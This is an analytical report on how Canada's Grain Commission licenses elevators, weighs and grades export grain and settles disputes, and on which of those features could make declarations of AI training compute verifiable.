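# Canada's official grain weighing and grading as a model for independent checks on AI training compute

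## How bulk grain is sold and how training compute is declared

The Canadian Grain Commission (the Commission), a federal agency in Winnipeg, licenses the companies that store and ship grain in bulk, sets the grades by which they sell it, and certifies the weight and quality of most cargoes that leave Canada by sea. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some governments now require developers to report it, and developers usually do the counting themselves. In both cases, outsiders have to rely on a quantity that an interested party measures. The question is how much of the grain system would work for compute.

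### From farm to ship

A farmer with a truckload of wheat usually drives it to a primary elevator, a facility that receives grain directly from farmers. The operator weighs the load and judges its grade, the quality class that largely fixes the price, and its dockage, the material that must be removed before the wheat can be assigned that grade. Under the Government of Canada's *Canada Grain Act* (1985), the operator then issues either a cash purchase ticket, which entitles the farmer to payment, or an elevator receipt, which entitles its holder to grain of the same kind, grade and quantity. The holder generally won't get the same grain back, because the wheat has gone into a bin with other people's. Since the load can no longer be separated out, the farmer's claim depends on the accuracy of the figures on the document.

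The Act sets out duties at each handover but doesn't state who would profit from an error, so this has to be inferred from who pays whom. At the primary elevator, the answer is fairly clear. Suppose, for illustration, that a truck holds 40 tonnes of wheat selling for $300 a tonne. A scale that reads 1 percent low costs the farmer $120, and an extra percentage point of dockage costs about the same. If the operator grades the wheat one step too low and the step is worth $15 a tonne, the farmer loses $600. Errors the other way favour the farmer. The grade depends most on judgment and, on these numbers, is also where a small mistake costs the most. Weather can make the judgment harder. *Canada's farmers and crop quality assessors confront damage after wet harvest* (BNN Bloomberg, October 2026) carried reports of damage to spring wheat after an unseasonably wet September.

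The farmer has some protection at this point. Farmers have the right to check the weight while the operator is weighing, and they can take a disagreement with the operator about grade or dockage to the Commission.

The wheat next travels by railway car to a terminal elevator, which receives grain from other elevators, cleans and stores it, and loads it for onward shipment. In 2006, the terminals were at Thunder Bay, Vancouver, Prince Rupert and Churchill, according to an archived Canadian Grain Commission page. The sender wants a high reading and the terminal operator wants a low one, because the operator will owe grain against the receipt it issues. If a car arrives short, it may have leaked or either scale may be wrong, and one reading is not enough to tell which. When one company owns both elevators, an error moves no money between owners, so the company has much less commercial reason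 to catch it.

Finally, the terminal loads the grain onto a ship, which generally takes between 35,000 and 60,000 tonnes, according to *Inspection, weighing and certification of export vessels*, the Canadian Grain Commission's archived description of how the work runs at 36 licensed terminals. At the illustrative price above, 1 percent of a 50,000-tonne cargo is worth $150,000. An exporter gains if the certificate overstates the weight or grade, and a terminal that loads less than it records keeps the difference. The buyer loses in either case, and may be overseas, unable to watch the weighing as the farmer could.

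### Where the official check falls

The Act requires official weighing and inspection chiefly when grain leaves a terminal elevator, immediately before or during discharge, and usually not when the farmer first sells it. Grain going from a terminal to another licensed elevator is exempt. Shipments to the United States are also exempt, from grading according to the Canadian Grain Commission's *Official grain inspection* and from weighing according to its *Grain weighing services*. Regulations or orders can require official checks when grain arrives at a terminal. These checks were routine before amendments in 2012, and older accounts of the system still describe them.

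So the law requires a check at the handover where the party at risk is absent. When farmers deliver grain, it relies more on the presence of two people with opposite interests, and the Commission steps in if they have a dispute. This is an interpretation of the statute's structure, not a rationale that Parliament gave, but it matters a good deal for compute, where there may be no second party present.

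The word "official" has a looser meaning for weighing than for inspection. Official inspection means that one of the Commission's inspectors samples and grades the grain. Official weighing means that a person authorized by the Commission supervises the weighing, or that someone does it in a manner the Commission authorizes. In practice the terminal's own staff weigh the cargo. During loading, automatic samplers approved by the Commission deliver grain to the inspection office, where inspectors analyse a sample for every 2,000 tonnes, or between 18 and 30 samples for a typical ship. The terminal operator sees the results in real time and may adjust the blend to meet the buyer's contract. Inspectors keep a composite sample to represent the whole cargo. The weight comes from scales that the Commission has approved, and when loading ends the operator sends in records to substantiate it. Commission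 staff review the records, follow up where they need to, and audit the weighing operations, but they have not been stationed in the terminals for weighing since 2012. The exporter receives the official certificate, called the Certificate Final, only after both the grade and the weight are settled.

The Canadian Grain Commission's *Official inspection of ships* reports that in 2025–26 the Commission issued 99.9 percent of first certificates within two business days of settling weight and grade, against a target of 90 percent. This figure doesn't show whether the weights were right.

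### Who the Commission answers to

Three full-time commissioners lead the Commission. The federal cabinet appoints them during good behaviour for renewable terms of up to seven years. The Act bars from the post anyone who deals commercially in grain or its carriage, directly or indirectly, whether as owner, shareholder, director, officer or partner. It also bars anyone with a financial or other interest in grain, "other than as a producer of grain." A commissioner who inherits a forbidden interest has six months to dispose of it. The Privy Council Office's recruitment notice *Assistant Chief Commissioner, Canadian Grain Commission*, which closes on 29 December 2026, still lists the ban and its exception among the terms of the job.

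The exception extends beyond farmers, because the statutory definition of "producer" includes a landlord, vendor or mortgage lender entitled to a share of a farmer's crop. It fits the Commission's stated purpose, which is to maintain quality standards and regulate grain handling "in the interests of the grain producers," to ensure a dependable commodity for domestic and export markets.

The Commission is therefore independent of the grain trade but not neutral. A foreign buyer relies on a certificate from an agency that has a duty to the sellers' side. This can still be reasonable for the buyer, since Canadian farmers as a group lose if importers stop believing Canadian certificates, but the protection is indirect and depends on repeated trade. About 90 percent of the Commission's funding comes from charges for its services, according to Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Reducing Red Tape*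 (2025), so the businesses whose grain it checks pay for much of the checking. Fees required by law threaten independence less than fees a client could take elsewhere, but they give the industry a lasting reason to press for less inspection.

The department traces the Act to 1912 and its last major update to 1971. Amendments in 2012 reworked the rules for terminals, but governments have brought substantive modernization to Parliament three times since 2007 and it has not become law. The department reports complaints that rules designed for the grain markets of the 1970s add cost and delay. The federal government's text of the Act, current to June 2026, shows no amendment since July 2020.

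### What training compute is

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training means finding good values for those numbers. A computer runs the model on a great many examples, measures the error, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats. Inference means running the trained model to get answers.

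Both processes consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and developers run them on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) built to do that arithmetic in bulk. A data center houses thousands of accelerators with the power, cooling and cabling they need to work together. The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Ten thousand accelerators that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for a hundred days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the training compute if everyone agrees on which operations to count.

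Regulators care about the total because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. Legal thresholds are therefore often set in FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's position, adds several practical reasons to verify compute. Leading models cannot be trained without it, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Large clusters are physical and hard to overlook, and the operations they perform can be counted. Access to chips can be restricted, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The supply is also concentrated, since one company, TSMC, makes approximately 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

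Training compute does not measure capability, because better algorithms or better data can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, as a general point about rules, that even robust proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of operations does not show whether the limit addresses the danger that prompted it. Training compute is closer to a cargo's weight than to its grade, in that an accurate figure is useful but does not measure quality.

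### Declared runs and undeclared uses

A developer may describe a training run falsely, for instance by understating its length, or may report one run accurately and leave out another that takes place elsewhere. Baker and colleagues base their framework for international verification on this distinction. For declared uses, a verifier has to establish that the models and outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the verifier has to show that declared work accounts for the use of every known data center, and then that no one has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, capable of a violation. They limit the problem to activity on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, and they say that many of the technologies they propose do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested.

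The grain system seems to answer the first question well, since an inspector has the cargo in front of them. It partly answers the second. An elevator holds a physical stock, and the Commission can order a count of it in certain circumstances. Wheat that bypassed the licensed elevators would still need trucks, bins and a berth, and 50,000 tonnes is difficult to hide. A finished AI model, by contrast, can be sent out of a building over a network cable. The chips are bulky enough to find, at least in large numbers, but an inspector would need records to learn how they were used last month.

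Grain sales and compute declarations also differ in who would object to a false figure. A developer whose run falls near a legal threshold gains by undercounting, and one that wants to impress investors may prefer to overcount. Neither error takes money from another party to the measurement, as a false weight does in a grain sale. Renting accelerators is the closest equivalent to a grain delivery, because the company that owns them keeps its own record of what it supplied. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would verify the notice before granting access. A developer that trains in its own data center has no such counterparty, like an exporter that also owns the terminal. The Board holds that self-reporting does not remove the need for external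 oversight.

This report tests whether the features that make a grain certificate credible would also make a statement of training compute credible. These features include a checker with no commercial stake, instruments that the checker approves, a retained sample, and a compulsory check at a point the goods must pass. The UN brief draws looser parallels with airlines that check passenger lists and banks that check identities. The comparison with Canadian grain is original analysis; preparation for it turned up no earlier published version, but did not include a systematic search. The most obvious problem with the comparison is that a doubtful cargo can be weighed again, whereas the operations in a training run are gone once it ends. The accelerators that performed them may already be doing other work, in smaller groups or for another customer.

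## Who must weigh grain, and what happens if they do not

No one can reweigh a truckload of wheat once the elevator operator has tipped it into a shared bin. Much of the Canada Grain Act concerns the period before that. It requires certain people to weigh the grain while it is still separate. If they fail to do so at one handover, the Act lets the other party rely on an earlier record.

Nearly all of these duties fall on people who hold a licence, so licensing comes first.

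### Licences and security

Section 42 of the current Act creates four classes of licence. Two are for the primary and terminal elevators already described. The third is for process elevators, which store grain for direct manufacture into other products, and the fourth is for grain dealers, who buy or handle western grain for reward and need not run an elevator. Section 44 forbids anyone to operate without a licence or an exemption. A licence lasts at most five years. The Commission may refuse one if the premises or equipment are unsuitable, or if the applicant was convicted under the Act in the previous twelve months and a licence would be against the public interest.

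The Commission learns where grain is and how it moves through the conditions of an elevator's licence. Under the *Canada Grain Regulations*, the operator must store all the grain it receives in a building described in its licence application. It must report any functional alteration to the building, the grain flows, or the sampling and control mechanisms within 15 days after the plans become available, and it must report damage to required equipment without delay. An inspector can then compare the elevator with its description. A data center operator could file a similar description, although the software that assigns work to chips changes much more often than a conveyor does.

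Some elevators need no licence, but their operators must still let the Commission see the elevators' records. This applies to elevators at seed-cleaning plants that handle only grain for seed, and to elevators whose operators act only as agents for licensees that have posted security for all the grain. Elevators at feed mills are exempt from licensing without that condition.

An applicant must normally give financial security, such as a bond or insurance, and the Commission sets the amount. The amount reflects what a primary elevator operator may owe farmers, or what a terminal operator may owe the holders of its receipts. By the 15th of each month, primary elevators, process elevators and grain dealers report what they owed at the end of the previous month and how much security they had posted against it. If a primary elevator owes farmers $2 million but has posted only $1.5 million, section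 49 lets the Commission order more security. If the operator fails before posting more, the regulations allow a farmer to claim up to the full value of a ticket, but only $1.5 million is available to meet all the claims, and the Act relieves the Commission of liability for the rest.

The security also has time limits. If the operator issues a cash purchase ticket on the day of delivery, the security covers a failure to pay only within the next 30 days. For an elevator receipt, the limit is 90 days from delivery. In either case, the farmer must notify the Commission in writing within 30 days of the failure.

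Security of this kind protects farmers from an operator that doesn't pay. It seems to do little for a farmer whose operator pays promptly for the wrong weight, because section 49 ties a farmer's claim to unmet payment or delivery obligations. That farmer would have to complain to the Commission, which can investigate the weighing under section 91 and order compensation under section 97.

The Commission uses a financial risk score to decide which licensees to audit and, in some cases, how much security to demand. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada reports that some companies believe they post too much security and object that they can't see how the Commission calculates the score, while farmers worry about coverage and compliance. In early 2025 the Commission brought in an outside consultant to review the model. The score concerns the risk that a company will fail financially, not the risk that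 it will misstate a weight, so a solvent company with an inaccurate scale could still score well.

Licensees, and anyone who sells grain to them, must also make declarations about the grain. Sections 83.1 to 83.3 leave the form, content and timing to regulation, and prohibit knowingly making a false or misleading statement in a declaration. A seller who is honestly mistaken does not breach that ban, so the declaration is useful mainly for recording what the seller claimed and when. The duty to weigh applies regardless of anyone's state of mind.

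### One cargo, three weighings

In late summer 2026, a ship at Churchill, on Hudson Bay, loaded about 30,000 tonnes of durum wheat for customers in Europe (Karpa, 2026, *For the first time in six years, the Port of Churchill shipped*). This example uses a cargo of that size to show how the rules apply, but all its other figures are invented. The price is $300 a tonne, as before. The wheat arrives from farms in 765 truckloads of 40 tonnes each, or 30,600 tonnes in all, of which 2 percent is dockage.

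Section 57 forbids the operator of a primary elevator to receive any grain without weighing it at the elevator, immediately before or during receipt. The operator then subtracts the dockage. If a 40-tonne load contains 0.8 tonnes of dockage, the farmer sells 39.2 tonnes and receives $11,760 at $300 per tonne. Section 64 gives whoever delivers the grain the right to check the weight. Under federal regulations, the farmer can also ask to be present at the dockage test, which the operator must perform on at least 1 kilogram of representative grain with a type of equipment the Commission has authorized. The operator issues the ticket or receipt without delay after unloading.

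No official weigher takes part in any of this. The farmer's protection is the right to be present at the weighing, which helps only if someone uses it. A hired driver with two more loads to haul may not look closely at the scale. But the right costs almost nothing to provide, and it applies at the only time when a second look at the scale can settle what the load weighed.

The primary elevator loads the wheat, with its dockage, into 340 railway cars at 90 tonnes each, and its records again total 30,600 tonnes. When the cars reach the terminal, section 69.1 requires the terminal operator to weigh the grain in a manner the Commission authorizes. The sender may ask for an outside weigher instead. The operator must then bring in a Commission-authorized third party of the operator's choice and give it access to the premises.

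This last detail weakens the protection somewhat. The Commission controls who is eligible and how they weigh, but a private weigher that wants more work has to stay on good terms with the company whose readings it checks. Private inspectors can also be part of an elevator's daily operations even when they are legally separate from it. According to NetNewsLedger's *Supreme Court places Montreal grain inspectors under federal labour law* (2026), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that inspectors at SGS Canada, a private inspection company, fall under federal labour law because their work is integral to grain elevators. The ruling was about which government regulates their employment, not about their honesty.

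Suppose the terminal's scale gives a total of 30,550 tonnes, 50 tonnes less than the sender's. After dockage, the disputed quantity is 49 tonnes of clean wheat, worth $14,700. If the terminal operator weighed the grain as the Act requires, the two companies have conflicting readings and must work out which is wrong. If the operator didn't weigh it, or ignored a request for a third party, section 69.2 lets the sender settle the transaction between them by relying on any document that states the weight before delivery, such as the primary elevator's record of 30,600 tonnes.

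Section 69.2 is probably the cleverest provision in this part of the Act because it gives the terminal operator a direct reason to weigh. An operator that fails to weigh the grain has to settle on an earlier recorded weight, which the other company may have produced. Nobody has to reconstruct the true weight, whereas proving and prosecuting the failure could leave the two companies to argue about the missing wheat. The earlier record need not be official, which makes the rule rather generous to a sender whose own scale reads high, but the operator can avoid that risk by weighing the grain. The default for quality is similar but harsher. If the operator fails to inspect the grain, the Commission may treat it as the highest grade of its kind.

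However, the rule settles accounts between a sender and a receiver, so it is of little use when one company is both. The right to demand third-party weighing has the same limitation, because it applies only if someone asks. Section 70.2 partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to require third-party or official weighing on arrival, by regulation or order, whether or not the sender wants it.

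The terminal removes the dockage and loads 30,000 tonnes of clean wheat onto the ship, making up the small difference from its own stock. Section 70.3 requires official weighing at this point. If the wheat were going to another licensed elevator, the terminal operator could weigh it without official supervision, in a manner the Commission authorizes, unless the receiving operator asked for a third party. The lighter rule makes sense because the receiver is a licensed business with its own scale.

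The receiving elevator also has a remedy that a foreign buyer lacks. If the first terminal skips its weighing, section 70.4 allows the receiver to refuse the grain. A receiver that accepts it must do the weighing itself and send samples to the Commission, which then determines the grade and dockage. Refusal is a strong remedy because it leaves the sender with a loaded train or ship and nowhere to put the grain.

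Under Section 75, a terminal needs the Commission's written permission to take back grain that has already passed official inspection on its way out. If the grain quietly went back into the bins, its inspection certificate would be worthless or even misleading.

### What a receipt promises

Like the farmer's receipt, the terminal's receipt for the trainload is a claim on equivalent wheat, not on the wheat in those 340 cars. Holders can transfer a receipt by endorsing it, much as they might a cheque. Under section 73, the holder's claim to the grain comes ahead of nearly all other claims, which matters if the operator goes bankrupt.

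Because receipts are claims on pooled grain, an operator could issue receipts for more grain than there is. Section 104 therefore forbids operators to issue a receipt for grain that never arrived, or to have two receipts outstanding for the same grain. Section 103 prohibits unlicensed businesses from issuing documents that look like receipts. The corresponding rule for compute would be that each hour of an accelerator's time can appear in only one account.

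Some owners want their own grain back, perhaps because it has a quality that the grade does not capture. The operator and owner then agree to keep a parcel in a specified space, which the Act calls special binning, and the receipt changes accordingly. The 2006 sample form for a *Combined Primary Elevator Receipt* provides for delivery of "the identical grain" when the owner surrenders the receipt and pays the charges.

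Weight can't show whether the operator kept that promise, because someone else's wheat could weigh the same. The regulations therefore require the operator and the person delivering the grain to put a sample in a container that will preserve its integrity and is of a type acceptable to the Commission. If they later disagree, the Commission can examine the sample. If it finds that the operator let the parcel lose its identity, it can order payment, replacement grain or both, provided it received written notice within 30 days after the grain reached a terminal or process elevator.

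Terminals may specially bin grain only as the regulations authorize, and the heaviest fines in the Act are for terminals that break this rule. The Act gives no reason for this. The reason may be that grain set aside for one customer is no longer available to the holders of ordinary receipts, who all draw on the common stock.

Training compute does not fit neatly into either of these arrangements. A customer who rents accelerators is like the holder of an ordinary receipt, and usually cares about getting the promised amount of computing, not which chips supply it. A regulator has to know what particular chips did, which is closer to special binning.

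### How wrong a scale may be

Each step in the example relies on a scale. Section 56 requires licensees to install and maintain the equipment that the regulations or a Commission order specify for efficient and accurate weighing. The Act does not set a percentage limit on error in a scale's readings. Another federal agency, Measurement Canada, administers separate weights and measures legislation that also covers scales used in trade.

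The Canadian Grain Commission also has a role in checking the equipment. An archived Commission page from 2006 lists inspecting scales in terminal and transfer elevators among its staff's duties. Parliament has since merged transfer elevators into the terminal class. Operators must keep weighing equipment, and the area around it, clean and accessible. An inspector who has reasonable grounds to believe that equipment can't weigh accurately must report it to the Commission, which can order a repair and forbid its use for up to 30 days.

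The type of error matters as much as its size. Suppose the terminal loads the ship in 3,000 batches of 10 tonnes, and each reading is typically off by 0.1 percent, or 10 kilograms. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical error in the total is 10 kilograms times the square root of 3,000, or about 550 kilograms, worth $165. If the scale instead reads 0.1 percent high every time, the errors add up, and the certificate overstates the cargo by about 30 tonnes of wheat, worth $9,000.

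Weighing more batches on the same scale will not reveal that it consistently reads too high or too low. The scale has to be tested with a known weight or compared with another scale. It is therefore useful for both the sender and the terminal to weigh the grain, even though their readings rarely match exactly. A terminal reading 50 tonnes below one sender's may be an accident, but if the terminal reads below every sender by a similar proportion, its scale is the more likely cause.

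Rounding works in the same way. The regulations require primary elevators to calculate dockage to the nearest 0.1 percent. Across 765 loads, the small gains and losses from rounding should roughly balance. An operator that always rounded up would take an extra 0.05 percentage points on average. Over 30,600 tonnes, that comes to about 15 tonnes, worth about $4,600. Farmers would lose no more than a few dollars on most loads, and few would think it worth a complaint.

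Primary elevators could once make another small deduction for shrinkage, the weight grain loses as dust and as residue left in equipment. Until July 2003 they could take up to 0.10 percent of the weight of ordinary dry wheat, according to the Canadian Grain Commission's *Questions and Answers about Shrinkage*. On the example's 30,600 tonnes, that would be nearly 31 tonnes, or about $9,200.

In a weigh-over, staff weigh all the grain in an elevator and compare the total with the elevator's records. The Commission had nine years of weigh-overs from primary elevators. Some elevators had lost more than the allowance and others less, and losses varied greatly between elevators and from year to year. The Commission concluded that it could not set a statistically reliable figure. Farmers had also argued that they should not pay for losses after they had delivered their grain. The Commission set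 the allowance at zero for primary elevators, and the current regulations set it at zero for deliveries at any licensed elevator.

Grain can still disappear under a zero allowance, but the rule assigns the loss to the company that has custody and can do something about it. The Commission acknowledged that companies might recover the money through higher charges or lower prices, so farmers may still have paid some of it. But an operator that reduced its losses could now keep the benefit, whereas a standard deduction would have paid it the same amount regardless of its losses. The weigh-over data are also a reason not to expect physical stocks to balance neatly, since the Commission could not find a normal discrepancy even for stored wheat.

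### Inspections and stock checks

Licensees must keep documents for at least six years on the grain they receive, store and ship. Primary elevators report on their operations weekly, and terminals report daily on the previous day's operations. A company that wanted to hide a false weight would have to keep it consistent with these reports and with the records of the railway, the sender and the buyer.

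Inspectors can test that consistency on site. Section 88 allows them to enter an elevator at any reasonable time if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it contains the licensee's grain or relevant records, which would be true of nearly any working elevator. They need a warrant or consent only to enter a dwelling. They may examine the equipment, take samples, and copy documents that they reasonably believe are relevant to compliance. The people in charge must give them reasonable assistance, and anyone who obstructs or knowingly misleads an inspector commits an offence. Inspectors may also seize documents that they have reasonable grounds to believe are evidence of an offence, but they can generally keep them for no more than 30 days unless a prosecution begins.

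The most intrusive power is the stock check in section 93. The Commission may order someone to weigh and inspect all the grain in an elevator, and may stop grain from entering or leaving for up to 30 days while they do it. Without this freeze, an operator could bring in wheat to cover a shortage or ship out a surplus before the count was finished.

Suppose the terminal in the earlier example held 10,000 tonnes of clean wheat before the train arrived. By the terminal's own scale, the train added 29,939 tonnes after dockage, and the ship took 30,000, so the books should show 9,939 tonnes left. If the stock check finds 9,985, the terminal has 46 tonnes more than its books show.

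The surplus is close to the 49 tonnes that the sender says went missing, which suggests that the reading on arrival was too low. It could also mean that the ship received 46 tonnes less than its certificate states, although official weighing makes that less likely. Dust and spillage reduce the stock, so the original surplus may have been larger. A stock check can show that the accounts as a whole are wrong without showing which entry is responsible, so an inspector would want to look at several trains and at the scale before concluding anything.

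The Commission can order a weigh-over only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the licensee has broken a licence condition or committed an offence, or that certain dangerous or defective conditions exist in the elevator. It must normally hear the licensee first, but if the public interest requires, it can act at once and hold the hearing as soon as feasible afterwards. In 2012, Parliament repealed the Act's definitions of a weigh-over and of the overages and shortages it might reveal.

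Under section 93, either a person the Commission authorizes or the licensee may do the weighing, so a company under suspicion could end up weighing its own grain. The Commission can choose somebody else, and in a serious case presumably would, but the Act does not require it to.

### Penalties

Under section 106, an elevator operator, inspector or weigher who knowingly states an incorrect weight commits an offence. A corporation can be fined up to $9,000 in the simpler form of trial and $18,000 in the more serious one. An individual can be fined up to $12,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. Overstating the example cargo by 1 percent would be worth $90,000, five times the largest corporate fine for a single offence. The maximum fine for irregular special binning at a terminal is $60,000, which is also less than $90,000.

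These amounts are unlikely to deter a company that loads grain by the shipload. The *Budget 2026 Implementation Act, No. 1*, as introduced in Parliament, has a division on agricultural fines and penalties that covers six statutes, but not the Canada Grain Act.

The threat to the licence is more serious than the fines, because a terminal can't lawfully operate without one, however much its owner is prepared to pay. On the same grounds as a stock check, the Commission can suspend a licence for up to 30 days, and for longer if a prosecution begins within that time. It can revoke the licence if a court finds the operator or the elevator's manager guilty of an offence, or if the operator breaches a licence condition or disobeys certain orders. The injured party can also recover its loss, because the Commission can file a compensation order in the Federal Court, where it has the force of a judgment.

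A sanction that closes a terminal also hurts the farmers and exporters who depend on it, so the Commission may be slow to impose one. Under the Act, any interested person may also ask the responsible minister to review the revocation of a licence, and the minister can direct the Commission to restore it.

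## How grades are set, assigned and disputed

The definition of the top grade of Canada Western Red Spring, a class of bread wheat, includes the phrase "reasonably well matured". An inspector can test a scale with a known weight, but there is no equivalent test for this phrase. The second grade may be moderately bleached or frost-damaged, and the third may be immature. The Canadian Grain Commission calls this overall visual quality the degree of soundness. According to its *Standard samples as a grain grading tool*, inspectors may interpret the definition differently.

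Quality is harder to define than weight, but easier to check later. A kilogram of wheat drawn fairly from a whole truckload can show the load's grade even a week later, when the rest of the wheat is in a shared bin, but it can't show how much the truck held. Training records might allow similar checks on AI if a small portion of the records could represent a whole run.

### Who defines a grade

The Commission creates grades by regulation and sets the specifications for each. A new regulation on western grain normally takes effect no earlier than the following August 1, when the crop year begins, and one on eastern grain no earlier than July 1. Under section 16 of the Act, in the Government of Canada's current text, the Commission must also avoid, where possible, changes that reduce the value of grain already in the grade.

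The Commission must consult its standards committees before changing a grading table. Under the Act, the Western Standards Committee has twelve farmers, two grain processors, two exporters, two people nominated by the deputy minister of agriculture, and a commissioner, an inspector and a scientist. The Commission can add up to four others. The farmers must be "actual producers", which excludes lenders who count as "producers" elsewhere in the Act only because they hold a mortgage on a crop.

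Farmers have 12 of the 21 regular seats on the grain standards committee, a majority they would lose if additional members brought the total to 25. In January 2026 they held 10 of the 22 filled seats, because two of their places were vacant and there were three additional members, according to the Canadian Grain Commission's *Grain standards committee members*. The Commission's *Grain standards committees’ terms of reference* allow members to consider the effects on international customers, but foreign buyers have no reserved seat and no member represents them alone.

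A commissioner chairs the committee, which makes recommendations by majority vote, and the Commission makes the final decision. Members who oppose a recommendation can have their comments recorded in the minutes, and the Commission publishes a summary within four weeks. The chair can close all or part of a meeting, and nobody may keep notes of the closed part.

This arrangement probably works for grain because the committee members want different things. A farmer benefits if slightly damaged wheat still earns a high grade, while a miller who pays for that grade wants damaged wheat kept out of it. If AI developers sat on a similar committee to define training compute, those near a legal threshold would all prefer a lower count, so the committee would also need members with a reason to argue for a higher one.

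### Primary and export standard samples

Graders need physical examples to apply words like "reasonably" and "moderately". Early in each crop year, grain companies and farmers send samples to the Commission. Its experts look for the main kind of damage, such as mildew after a wet harvest or frost damage after an early frost, and study how well the grain performs in use. They then prepare reference samples for the grades that need them. In October 2026, BNN Bloomberg carried reports of damage to wheat and to pulse crops such as peas and lentils. The previous year's reference samples may be a poor guide to a crop like that. When quality has changed little, the committee can recommend reusing them.

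For each grade, the committee chooses the sample that best represents the minimum for that grade. This primary standard sample shows the worst-looking wheat that still qualifies. Inspectors use it as a guide for most grain, including what farmers deliver to primary elevators.

The Act provides for a different sample, the export standard sample, when western grain leaves a terminal or process elevator. The committee chooses this sample to represent the average of the grain of a given grade arriving at elevators, and that average becomes the minimum visual quality for grain going out. The rule covers red spring wheat and amber durum that the Commission expects to be exported, and other western grain that the Commission refers to the committee.

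The Act does not explain the higher standard, but its purpose is probably to limit blending. No such score exists, but suppose inspectors could rate soundness out of 100, a grade required at least 80, and wheat arriving in that grade averaged 86. If outgoing wheat needed only 80, a terminal could mix equal amounts of 86-point and 74-point wheat and sell all of it under the higher grade. An export standard of 86 would prevent this. Without the higher standard, foreign buyers could expect grain that barely met the minimum for its grade.

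An average also changes with each harvest. After a bad autumn, a buyer may get worse-looking wheat under the same grade name, although the grade's written specifications still apply.

Inspectors grade grain partly on appearance, but they must also take account of protein, where it applies, and other criteria they can't judge by eye. The Canadian Grain Commission says exporters can pay for a letter of analysis, in which its laboratory reports measurements such as a cargo's protein content or its level of mould toxins. The written specifications take priority over the primary standard sample, so an inspector can't use the sample to refuse a grade to grain that meets them. Without the Commission's permission, grain from a variety not registered in Canada can receive only the lowest grade for its kind, even if it otherwise meets the specifications for a higher one.

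### From the grain stream to the certificate

An official inspection starts with the sample, and careful grading can't correct an unrepresentative one. A sampler that took grain only from the top of a moving stream could miss broken kernels or dust lower down. The Canadian Grain Commission's *Sampling Systems Handbook and Approval Guide* says the Commission will generally approve only automatic samplers that take a proportional sample across the entire stream and then reduce it proportionally. The elevator company installs, tests and maintains the sampler, but must do so under an inspector's direction.

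At one sample for every 2,000 tonnes, the 30,000-tonne durum cargo in the earlier example would yield 15 samples. The inspector compares the grain with the standard, takes account of the measured criteria, and assigns the highest grade the grain qualifies for. The certificate also states any dockage that must be removed for the grain to qualify for that grade. When a cargo leaves a terminal, the certificate goes with the shipping documents. If the grain later spoils, the Commission's staff must cancel the certificate, inspect the grain again and issue a new certificate.

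The sample becomes the Commission's property. The Act requires an inspector to keep it for at least 15 days, but the regulations now require at least six months and allow up to ten years. That is long enough for a ship to arrive and for the buyer to complain. A buyer needs a Certificate Final to dispute a cargo. When the period ends, the Commission offers the samples for sale by public tender and discards any that don't sell.

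### When a farmer disagrees

When wheat arrives at a primary elevator, the operator must keep at least 1 kilogram from each load, drawn from a sample that both the operator and the person delivering consider representative. If the farmer and the operator disagree about the grade or dockage, section 61 requires the operator to issue an interim receipt. The operator sends the kilogram to the Commission, an inspector examines it, and the operator replaces the interim receipt with a final document based on the result. The Commission calls this a Final Quality Determination, and the operator must pay the farmer according to it.

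The Commission reformed this process in September 2022. When it proposed the change, *CGC Proposing Regulatory Changes to Dispute Mechanism* explained that many farmers hire someone else to haul their grain and so are not there to object. Under the current rules in the Commission's *How to request a Final Quality Determination*, a farmer has seven calendar days from delivery to request a determination and need not have been present. The request can concern grade, dockage, moisture or protein in any of the 21 regulated grains, and the Commission bills the elevator.

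The National Farmers Union supported the proposal in its *submission to cgc subject to inspectors grade and dockage consultation*, arguing that a binding decision gives farmers some power against companies that can unfairly downgrade their grain. The reform does not cover weight, which can't be measured from a sample.

A farmer who accepts the grade on the spot may give up the rest of the seven days. Under the Government of Canada's regulations, the operator may stop keeping the sample once the farmer has agreed to the grade and dockage and a receipt or ticket has been issued. After that, nobody can request a determination.

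Another weakness is that the company whose judgment is in question usually holds the evidence. According to the Canadian Grain Commission's *Fulfill a request for Final Quality Determination*, the farmer can't submit the sample directly, and the operator stores it if the two sides can't agree on who should. The farmer can insist that the operator divide out the portion in front of whoever delivered the grain, and both must approve the container. The rules are stricter for specially binned grain, which the owner wants kept separate. The person delivering the grain secures the sample with a lock or seal, and the operator keeps it in a locked cabinet or storeroom for at least 30 days.

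Either side can appeal within 15 days to the chief grain inspector for Canada, whose decision is final. The chief inspector examines the same kilogram, so an appeal can correct a grading mistake but not a sampling mistake.

These rights also depend on the buyer's licence. Grain dealers and process elevators don't have to sample on receipt or settle grade disputes through the Commission. AFSC, Alberta's public crop insurer, takes this into account by accepting the grade on a sales receipt only if the buyer has a primary or terminal licence, as its *Grades for crops sold to grain dealers, private buyers and process elevators* explains. One theme of the Canadian Grain Commission's *What We Heard Report* on the reform was whether to extend the dispute process to every class of elevator.

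### How often the elevator was wrong

In November 2023 the Canadian Grain Commission began comparing the elevator's result with its own after every request. By July 2024, 31 farmers had made 79 requests, which led to 221 assessments. The percentages in the table come from the Commission's *Final Quality Determination results and follow up*. I take "better" and "worse" there to mean for the farmer.

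| Elevator's result for | Assessments | Same, or within accepted variation | Better than the Commission's | Worse than the Commission's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 68 | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| Dockage | 70 | 53% | 10% | 37% |
| Protein | 24 | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| Moisture | 59 | 98% | 0% | 2% |

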